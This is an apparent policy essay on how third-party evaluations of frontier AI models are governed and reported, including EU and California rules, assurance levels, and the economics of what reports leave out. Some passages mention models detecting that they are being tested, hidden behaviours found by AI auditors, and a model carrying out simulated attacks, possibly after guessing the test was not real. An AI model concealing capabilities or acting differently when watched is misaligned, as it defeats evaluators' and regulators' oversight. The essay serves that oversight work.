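The Code requires companies to give evaluators "adequate access". Depending on what is appropriate for the test, this can include the model's internal numerical values, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators should also get relevant information about the training data and earlier test results, enough computing power to repeat tests, and engineering help to find software faults or refusals that lower the scores. The company needs the evaluators' express permission to store or analyse their inputs or the model's answers, which helps keep private tests confidential.

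"Adequate" is open to interpretation, so a company could maintain that black-box access was adequate for a particular risk and an evaluator might disagree. But the company has to describe the access it gave, so the AI Office can at least see what they are disagreeing about.

A company can go without outside evaluators in two cases. In the first, the model is similar to, or safer than, one whose risks are already acceptable. It must score no higher than that model on suitable benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk, and the company must have no reason to expect new dangers. In the second, the company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The Code's example of an adequate early search is a public call open for 20 business days. The Model Report must explain which exception applied, and in the second case the company must account for the extra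 uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

The Future of Life Institute (2025) assessed eight developers, including three Chinese ones, against the Code's requirements on outside evaluators. The Code can therefore influence how outsiders judge a company even if the company has not signed it.

#### What the public gets

The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. But a company must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. The summary must include high-level descriptions of the results and the safeguards. The European Commission's text doesn't explicitly require the summary to name the evaluators or describe their access.

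Unlike a reader of the public summary, a regulator with the full Model Report can compare the company's account with the evaluator's and read details that would help an attacker if they were public. A hospital deciding whether to buy the model can't see the report, so it has to trust that the AI Office read it carefully and would act if something was wrong.

If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can submit an interim report when it releases the model and the full report up to 15 business days later. The interim report must explain why the company decided to go ahead, but it needn't include the outside evaluators' reports, so the AI Office might not receive those until three weeks after release.

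The Code also requires a Model Report to list obsolescence criteria, the conditions under which the case for releasing the model would no longer hold. All twenty reports in *Audit Cards* lacked them. The company must update the report if one of these conditions occurs, if the model gains new tools, or if better test methods suggest that the original assessment was seriously wrong. It must also update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Each update comes with a log of what changed and why, but the full version again goes to the AI Office.

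### American laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large developer that releases a new frontier model to publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". The developer doesn't have to name those evaluators, state what it paid them or describe their access. A sentence such as "two outside firms tested the model for biological risks" might be enough to meet the requirement on third-party evaluators.

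Two provisions of the law make even a short disclosure more useful. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. If they redact something, they must also describe the kind of information removed and the reason, as far as they can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. This tells readers that something is missing, which they wouldn't know if the developer had simply left out a detail the law didn't require.

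More state laws are on the way. California's governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405 in September 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois' SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028. Auditors of hiring tools in New York City can produce similar-looking reports from very different evidence, which suggests that the details of an audit requirement matter a great deal. For a reader of an Illinois audit, the most important details would be who may act as an auditor, what the company must show the auditor and how much of the result becomes public.

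The accord that leading AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary, so it gives readers no legal right to any of this information.

### International guidance for evaluators

Most technical standards offer evaluators guidance on good practice and have no legal force. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The network has ten members, including the EU, the UK, the US and Japan. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the document as the network's first best-practice guidance, intended for third-party evaluators. The document builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

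The document covers tests in which software, often another language model, grades the answers. It recommends that evaluators record the model's settings, its exact version, the company that served it, and whether its safeguards were on. If evaluators tried to bypass the safeguards, they should record their method and the result. They should also report the uncertainty in their results and any signs that the model detected it was being tested.

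Much of the advice is about elicitation. Evaluators often try many prompts and settings and keep the best, which can inflate a score if they use the same questions for tuning and for the final score. The document recommends splitting the questions into three sets: two to five for early exploration, 70–80% of the total for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score.

This can make a small test very imprecise. If a 100-question benchmark keeps 25 questions for the final score, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, compared with about 10 points for the full 100. The network acknowledges that its percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of questions usually matters more. A reader therefore needs to know how many questions there were and how the evaluators split them.

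Much of the guidance covers keeping records rather than publishing them. An evaluator could document every setting, store the logs and release only a headline score. Keeping those records would still be an improvement because someone could check the work later, but it wouldn't help an outside reader today. The document also contains no guidance on disclosing who the evaluators are, who paid them or what conflicts of interest they have.

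The guidance is also narrow in scope. It leaves out red-teaming, tests of AI agents, tests of a model's propensities, studies of whether a model helps people do something harmful, and the interpretation of results. Most of the outside work in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra falls into one of these categories, with SecureBio's knowledge questions the clearest exception. The narrow scope is reasonable for a first document, since new evaluators are likely to begin with automated tests, and the network plans to look at agents next. For now, an evaluator could follow the guidance closely and still have no agreed way to report the tests that matter most for a dangerous model.

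Individual members have published advice on some of the missing subjects, including a Canadian paper on what evaluators should share or withhold. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has addressed another gap with its AEF-1 standard, which sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in third-party evaluations.

### The assurance levels AAL-1 to AAL-4

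Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels, which rate confidence in an audit's conclusions and are separate from the access levels AL1 to AL3. A high assurance level doesn't mean that a company is safe, because an auditor could conclude with high confidence that its safeguards are terrible.

| Level | Length of the audit | Main access | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with the chain of thought and classifiers on or off | Abilities that take sophisticated elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
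| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, internal safety documents and staff interviews | Problems in areas the auditors didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models and authority to examine anything | Extremely sophisticated deception; tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several independent teams, tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

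The proposal sets rules on auditor independence for each level. At AAL-1, auditors make standard disclosures of conflicts of interest. At AAL-2, they also disclose the terms of their engagement, avoid depending financially on one client, and observe a waiting period when moving between auditing and industry. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit, and an oversight body receives the full reports.

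The levels should also affect how auditors word their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues' example for AAL-1 begins, "Within our three-week evaluation using API access, we found no evidence". Readers learn from this how long the auditors had and roughly what they could use, which they would not learn from "no dangerous capability found" alone.

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027 if serious investment began soon. Apollo Research's three-day test of GPT-6 Astra was shorter than a typical AAL-1 audit.

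Cost is an obvious objection. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. These sums are large for a start-up but small for a leading developer. The smallest contribution that Koivula and Tlaie propose for each company, $10 million, would pay for at least 16 AAL-1 audits. A shortage of qualified auditors is probably a bigger obstacle.

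Two AAL-1 audits might also cover different risks, and one might last two weeks and the other two months. The level alone doesn't show these differences, so an auditor who publishes it still needs to publish the facts it is based on.

### The rules and standards compared

The table compares the EU's and California's rules with the network's guidance and two proposals from researchers. "No" means the text does not specifically require or recommend disclosing the information.

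| | Evaluator's identity | Payment and conflicts | Access | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, report to the AI Office (rules apply from August 2025) | Yes, with reasons for the choice | No | Yes | Yes |
| EU Code, public summary (same date) | No | No | No | High-level results only |
| California's SB 53, public report (from January 2026) | Only the extent of outside involvement | No | No | Summary of assessments and results |
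| International network's guidance (July 2026, voluntary) | No | No | Partly: model version, provider and safeguards | Yes, for automated tests |
| Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels (proposal) | Yes | Yes, more at higher levels | Yes | Yes |
| *Audit Cards* checklist (proposal) | Expertise and background | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The column for payment and conflicts of interest has the fewest entries. Only the two proposals include this information, and neither has legal force. Staufer and colleagues think its omission from the draft Code is understandable, given the many demands on the drafters and industry complaints of heavy-handedness, though disclosing who paid for an evaluation takes only a sentence.

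### Do templates work?

Templates can help busy evaluators remember what to include, and they make reports easier to compare. Staufer and colleagues argue that future rules should include templates because general principles leave too much open. Several of the experts they interviewed wanted more standard guidance on how long evaluations should take. Until a law specifies this, publishing how long each test took would help evaluators agree on what is normal.

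Little direct evidence shows that templates improve evaluation reports. Developers widely adopted the model card template, but *What's documented in AI?* found that they filled in the training section most consistently and were least likely to fill in the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation. A widely used template can therefore still leave readers without the information they most need to judge a model's safety.

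The same study added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had short cards or none, and found a moderate association with more downloads. If users prefer well-documented models, developers have a commercial reason to complete the form. They may have less reason to disclose facts that make a test look less independent.

Guidance doesn't guarantee disclosure, even by the organisation that wrote it. *Audit Cards* gave METR's guidance on company safety policies a point for integrity, but gave none to the three METR reports in its sample. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the guidance was for developers and METR publishes some facts about its funding elsewhere.

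Boxes are also easy to fill without giving anything away. These invented answers would all count as responses:

| Field | Uninformative answer | Useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | "Qualified independent experts" | The organisation's name, and the relevant experience of the four people who did the work |
| Conflicts | "Managed under our policy" | The developer paid a fixed fee equal to 12% of the evaluator's annual income |
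| Access | "Adequate access" | Helpful-only version, classifiers off, no fine-tuning, 20 business days |
| Methods | "State-of-the-art elicitation" | Six prompts, two harnesses and ten attempts at each task |

The European Commission's Code uses the terms "adequate" and "state-of-the-art", which are reasonable in a rule that has to cover many kinds of test. But a company that merely repeats them in its report tells the reader only that it believes it complied. A field for a name, a date or a number is much harder to fill in without disclosing something specific.

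Ready-made text carries a similar risk. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a developer's safety policy might look like, drawing mainly on the EU's Code and partly on SB 53. It includes sections on outside assessors and the contents of model reports. Using it could save a small company weeks of work, but a company could also copy its promises without planning how to keep them.

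Very rigid templates also cause problems. A form designed for multiple-choice tests has no suitable fields for a month of improvised red-teaming, and evaluators may choose tests because they fit the form. Long checklists also take time away from testing, so a short list of required items, with the rest optional, would probably suit small evaluators better. The required items could be the evaluator's name, who paid, the model version, the safeguards, the dates and the right to publish.

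Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise". Their main remedy is a non-profit body to oversee auditors, modelled on the one that oversees financial auditors in the US, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors can. That would reduce the incentive to answer vaguely, because at present a vague answer usually has no consequences for the company.

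## What can a reader conclude when a report is silent?

A missing detail is only weak evidence that a test was bad, because evaluators leave things out for many reasons unrelated to the result. But without the detail, readers can't tell a strong test from a weak one, so they should have less confidence in a reassuring result. How much less depends on what is missing, why it is probably missing, and whether the evaluators found anything.

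### Why evaluators leave details out

For *Audit Cards*, Staufer and colleagues interviewed ten people but used only eight of the interviews. The other two were off the record, and the team couldn't confirm the attributions in time for publication. At least four of the eight interviewees worked for third-party evaluators, one developed evaluations at a leading AI company, and one worked in government.

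The interviewee from the AI company blamed omissions about evaluators' selection and training on a lack of time and faith in technical details. They also found it hard to measure time and other resources when an evaluation was chaotic, so some reports may omit the hours worked because nobody counted them.

Two interviewees pointed out that developers choose whether to give outsiders access to their models. An evaluator who depends on a developer's goodwill has little reason to press for permission to publish the terms of access, so a report's silence about them may suit the developer more than the evaluator. Staufer and colleagues think that regulatory gaps and market failures have to be fixed before evaluators can report more about them.

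Evaluators also write mainly for technical readers, who want to repeat a test or learn how to get better performance from a model. Those readers need the prompts and the scoring rule more than the name of whoever paid. Policymakers might care more about who paid, but they tend to skim the reports, so evaluators probably hear few complaints about leaving it out.

These explanations are plausible, but they come from very few people, some of whom write these reports. In the published answers, nobody said that a detail was left out because it would have looked bad, though people don't readily admit that about their own work. The interview guide also included a question for managers about how easily they could mislead readers if they wanted to, but the summary of the interviews doesn't include any answers to it.

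### What evaluators have good reason to withhold

Canada's AI Safety Institute gives advice on secrecy in the AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, one of a series of posts by members of the international network that published the guidance on automated tests. It recommends as much transparency as possible by default, with exceptions for three kinds of material:

- datasets with dangerous contents, such as detailed answers to questions about making weapons
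- findings from adversarial tests that would help someone misuse a model
- test questions that developers might later use, deliberately or not, to train their models

The right amount of detail also depends on the audience. The public should get enough to understand the result. Trusted bodies, such as governments, can receive more sensitive material under suitable controls, and the developer may need a full account of each weakness to fix it. A detail missing from a public report may therefore have reached a regulator or the developer in private.

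When evaluators withhold something, the institute wants them to publish a substitute. If a dataset is dangerous, they can explain how they created and checked it, and perhaps include made-up examples. Training on test questions is harder to prevent, because a developer could use even a published sample to generate similar questions. The institute thinks evaluators would have to withhold a large proportion of the questions to reduce this risk substantially, and notes that they still disagree about how much to withhold.

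All these exceptions concern the contents of a test. The institute includes conflicts of interest in the minimum that evaluators should disclose. The first three rows of the table follow the institute's advice, and the others apply similar reasoning to details that reports often omit.

| Detail | Could publishing it do harm? | What evaluators could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers about weapons or hacking | Yes, they could help an attacker | How the evaluators wrote and checked them, with made-up examples |
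| Working jailbreaks | Yes, others could copy them | A general description of the test |
| Private test questions | Yes, a developer could train on them | The subjects, format and number of questions |
| Whether the safeguards were on | Rarely | The fact itself |
| Length of access | Rarely | The number of days and people |
| Who paid | Rarely | The payer's name |
| The evaluator's name | Rarely, except for some government work | The organisation, without the names of individuals |

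Developers and evaluators can have commercial reasons for keeping some of the less dangerous details private. Competitors could use an evaluator's exact fee to undercut it, and the dates of a test could reveal a launch that the developer hasn't announced. But naming the payer doesn't reveal the fee, and the dates are usually harmless once the model is out. When a report omits these facts, public safety is an unlikely reason, and the cause may instead be habit, haste, a restrictive contract or embarrassment.

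When a detail must stay private, a visible redaction is better than silence. Staufer and colleagues call redaction a simple method with plenty of precedent, and cite research on companies that redact trade secrets when they first sell shares to the public.

### The case for assuming the worst

Economists have a strong argument for treating silence as bad news. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates it with a seller whose boxes each hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each box and can't lie about it. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have made more money by promising at least seven. By the same reasoning, buyers should conclude that an unlabeled box is empty. Sellers who understand this will label every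 box with the true number.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same conclusion about a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but can't misreport them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything the salesman withholds is very unfavourable, so the salesman's best strategy is to disclose everything.

Economists call this process "unraveling", because disclosure spreads from the best sellers to the rest. Suppose five evaluators had 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 days with a model, and readers know these figures but not which evaluator had which. If nobody discloses, readers will assume each evaluator had the average, 15 days. The evaluators with 20 and 25 days therefore gain by disclosing. That lowers the average for the other three to 10, so the one with 15 days discloses too. The average for the last two is then 7.5, so the one with 10 days also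 discloses. Only the evaluator with five days stays silent, and readers can infer from its silence that it had five.

Taken literally, this argument implies that some developers had hardly any access to their own models, which is absurd. Of the 13 reports in the *Audit Cards* sample that disclosed nothing about access or resources, nine were developers' documents about their own models.

### Why the argument fails for evaluation reports

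Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, list eight assumptions behind the unraveling result and note that sellers in many markets disclose much less than it predicts. Restaurants, for instance, usually have not displayed their hygiene reports until regulators required it. Hospitals with high ratings often advertise them, but average hospitals don't advertise theirs.

Several of the eight assumptions are false for evaluation reports. One is that disclosure is no burden. An evaluator under a confidentiality agreement may need the developer's permission to publish even a sentence saying that a test lasted nine days. When disclosure is a burden, only sellers above a certain quality disclose, so a silent report could reflect anything from a mediocre test to a terrible one.

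Readers also have to know the range of possible quality. In the example with five evaluators, they knew the length of every evaluation in advance, but real readers have little idea how long evaluations usually take, partly because so few reports say. They then have to notice that a fact is missing and draw the right conclusion, which is a lot to expect of someone skimming the summary.

The theory assumes that quality can be measured on a single scale. But one evaluator might have two months with a model and no access to its chain of thought, while another has full access for three days. Neither test is clearly better, so neither evaluator can be sure that disclosing these details will make its work look better than the other's.

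Some sellers may not know the quality of what they are selling. *Certification Design with Common Values* summarises a 1985 result by the economist Ronald Dye that sellers with bad products can then stay silent and be mistaken for uninformed ones. Similarly, if some report writers don't know how many hours the testers worked, others who know the number was small can stay silent without revealing it.

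Developers may also leave out details to avoid setting a precedent. Dranove and Jin describe sellers who withhold a good result because they fear having to disclose a worse one later. A developer that announces a 20-day evaluation of one model could find it awkward to admit that the next evaluation lasted three days.

Milgrom's conclusion also depends on the buyer being able to detect that the salesman is withholding something. In effect, the buyer can check the claim "I have reported everything I know". Readers of a system card can't check that claim, because they have no way to see that a developer commissioned another evaluation and never mentioned it. They can detect only some omissions, such as a missing test length, since every test had one.

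Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one he reported. A reader can sensibly treat a short summary of a long report the same way, although developers sometimes include bad news, as OpenAI did in its overview of GPT-6 Astra.

Requiring developers to publish every evaluation might not solve the problem, because they might commission fewer of them. Dranove and Jin give the similar example of a drug company that studies side effects less because it would have to disclose whatever it found. A duty to disclose only a test's length and who paid for it is less likely to have this effect, because it doesn't force anyone to publish an alarming result.

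### An experiment on missing information

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory with a simple game. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then had to act either way. The researchers also asked senders what they expected receivers to do, and asked receivers what they believed.

Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were "insufficiently skeptical" about what senders withheld, unless they had repeated feedback. Senders' expectations about receivers were accurate on average and closely related to how much they withheld, so senders seem to have understood that withholding bad news would work.

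A game like this is much simpler than a system card. Evaluators can have innocent reasons for leaving something out, so their readers shouldn't be as suspicious as receivers should be in theory. But readers rarely find out later what a report omitted, so they don't get the repeated feedback that might teach them to be more skeptical. Their likely mistake is to trust a silent report too much.

### How much a missing detail matters

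An example with invented numbers shows how much an omission can matter. In the example, 200 of 1,000 new models (20%) have a dangerous capability. The tests never flag a model that lacks the capability, but they sometimes miss one that has it.

If 200 of 1,000 models have a dangerous capability, a strong test that detects it 90% of the time misses 20 of them. The 800 models without the capability also get a clean result, so 20 of the 820 models with clean results are dangerous, or 2.4%. A weak test, perhaps run with the safeguards on and only a few days of access, detects the capability 40% of the time. It misses 120 dangerous models, so 120 of the 920 models with clean results are dangerous, or 13%.

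If *p* is the chance of a dangerous capability before the test and *d* is the detection rate, the chance after a clean result is:

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

If the report omits the details, a reader might think the two tests are equally likely. The average detection rate is then 65%, and the chance of a dangerous capability after a clean result is 8%, more than three times the figure for a reader who knows the test was strong.

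Selective publication has a similar effect. Suppose a test detects 90% of dangerous models, but half of the detections go unreported and readers see a clean result instead. Reported detections fall from 180 to 90, so 110 of the 910 apparently clean models, or 12%, are dangerous. In the formula, the detection rate falls from 0.9 to 0.45. A clean result is therefore only slightly more reassuring than one from a 40% test whose detections are all reported.

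| Reader's belief about the test | All detections reported | Half of detections unreported |
|---|---|---|
| Strong (detects 90%) | 2.4% | 12% |
| Strong or weak, equally likely | 8% | 14% |
| Weak (detects 40%) | 13% | 17% |

The calculation so far treats silence as neutral. But if evaluators with strong tests are more likely to describe their access, silence is some evidence that the test was weak. Suppose half of the reports on strong tests describe access, but only a tenth of the reports on weak tests do. After a clean result and no description, the chance of a dangerous capability is then about 9.5%, up from 8% when silence is neutral. In the extreme case, unraveling, every report on a strong test describes access, so silence would mean that the test was weak, and the chance would be 13%. The less often evaluators with strong tests disclose their access, the less a reader can infer from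 silence.

None of these inputs is an estimate for a real model. Nobody knows how often real evaluations miss dangerous capabilities, but a 40% detection rate isn't unreasonably low. In *AuditBench*, the AI investigator with an ordinary chat interface found hidden behaviours slightly less than 40% of the time. The starting probability is also uncertain. If it were 50%, a clean result would lower it to 9% with the strong test and 37.5% with the weak one.

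### Clean results and positive findings

Limited access casts much more doubt on a failure to find a capability than on a detection. If a test has no false alarms, a detection proves that the capability exists, whether the evaluators had three days or three months, though more time or deeper access might have revealed something worse.

The difference is smaller if tests can raise false alarms. If 5% of the harmless models in the example failed the test, there would be 40 false alarms. A positive finding would then be right 82% of the time with the strong test (180 out of 220) and 67% of the time with the weak one (80 out of 120). Even a positive finding from the weak test should therefore raise a reader's concern well above the original 20%.

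The outside tests of GPT-6 Astra produced both reassuring and worrying findings. Apollo Research put little weight on its own reassuring results. The UK's AI Security Institute saw Astra carry out simulated attacks, which would count as evidence however short the test had been. More time might have helped the institute work out whether Astra attacked only because it had correctly guessed that the situation wasn't real.

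A positive finding needs context. A model might pass a hacking test because it remembers the answers from its training data, and a success with the safeguards off doesn't mean that customers could get the same help. But evaluators can often let someone check a positive finding, for instance by privately sharing the working attack, while they have no equivalent way to show that a capability is absent.

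The asymmetry reverses when a developer is advertising its model's abilities. A high score on a mathematics benchmark is then the reassuring result, so the most worrying omissions are those that could hide an inflated score, such as not mentioning extra attempts or training on the test questions.

### Checking what reports disclose

Developers and evaluators could lie, so more disclosure might give readers false confidence. Grossman's argument depends on truthful statements that someone can later verify, and he points out that some statements are easier to check than others. A doctor's claim to be the best in the world at treating ulcers is hard to refute because "best" is too vague. It is much easier to look up where the doctor went to medical school and how many malpractice suits the doctor has faced.

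An evaluation report's claim that evaluators had "appropriate" access is too vague to disprove. If a developer instead writes that an evaluator had the helpful-only version of the model for 20 days, the evaluator and several of the developer's employees know whether that is true. Most readers still can't check it, but lying about it is riskier for the developer than giving a vague assurance.

A detection rate is harder to verify than a date. Dranove and Jin describe how local motor vehicle departments secretly test emissions inspectors, who can win business by passing cars that should fail. An oversight body could similarly give evaluators a model with a hidden ability and record how often they found it. This would be expensive, and planted abilities may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, but it would at least measure the evaluators' skill, which readers otherwise have to guess.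 Someone would also have to check the oversight body, a problem Dranove and Jin point out.

Even truthful disclosure can backfire. Dranove and Jin cite research by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, which found that people don't discount advice enough when they learn that the adviser has a conflict of interest, and that the adviser may feel freer to exaggerate after disclosing it. Disclosing who paid therefore doesn't make a conflict harmless, but a reader who doesn't know about the conflict has no reason to discount the report at all.

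### The cost of reporting

The other main objection, which Staufer and colleagues acknowledge, is that writing about a test takes time away from doing it. If each of the roughly seventy questions on their checklist took ten minutes, the whole list would take almost 12 hours, or a quarter of the time two people have in three working days.

Disclosure need not take that much work. Evaluators usually know the most useful facts already, such as whether the safeguards were on, and they can write most of the answers after their access ends. Facts about their funding change little from one report to the next. The Canadian institute also recommends matching the amount of disclosure to the system's risk.

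Readers could benefit from better documentation even if it left less time for testing. Suppose that documenting a strong test reduced its detection rate from 90% to 85%. After a clean result, a reader who knew how strong the test was would put the chance of a dangerous capability at 3.6%, compared with 8% for a reader who couldn't tell whether it was strong or weak. The developer might still prefer the extra testing, because it already knows what the evaluators did and could fix any additional problems they found.

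### Questions to ask about any report

The order of these questions matters because the early answers determine how much weight the result can bear.

1. **What does the report claim, and did the evaluators find anything?** A clean result about what a model can do needs the most supporting detail.
2. **Which version did they test, and were the safeguards on?** If the safeguards were on, a clean result is mainly evidence about the product. If the report doesn't say, readers shouldn't assume they were off.
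3. **What access did the evaluators have, and for how long?** If this is missing, allow for a weak test.
4. **How hard did they try?** Look for the number of attempts, the tools and the treatment of refusals, since a few failed attempts rule out very little.
5. **Who ran the test, who paid, and who could block publication?** If the developer could block it, consider what other results might exist.
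6. **Is the missing information available elsewhere?** The evaluator's website may have a fuller report or a funding policy.
7. **Would publishing the missing detail be dangerous?** If so, look for a substitute, such as a description of the dataset or a statement from someone who has seen it. If not, ask the developer or evaluator for it, and until they answer, give a clean result only as much weight as a weak test would deserve.
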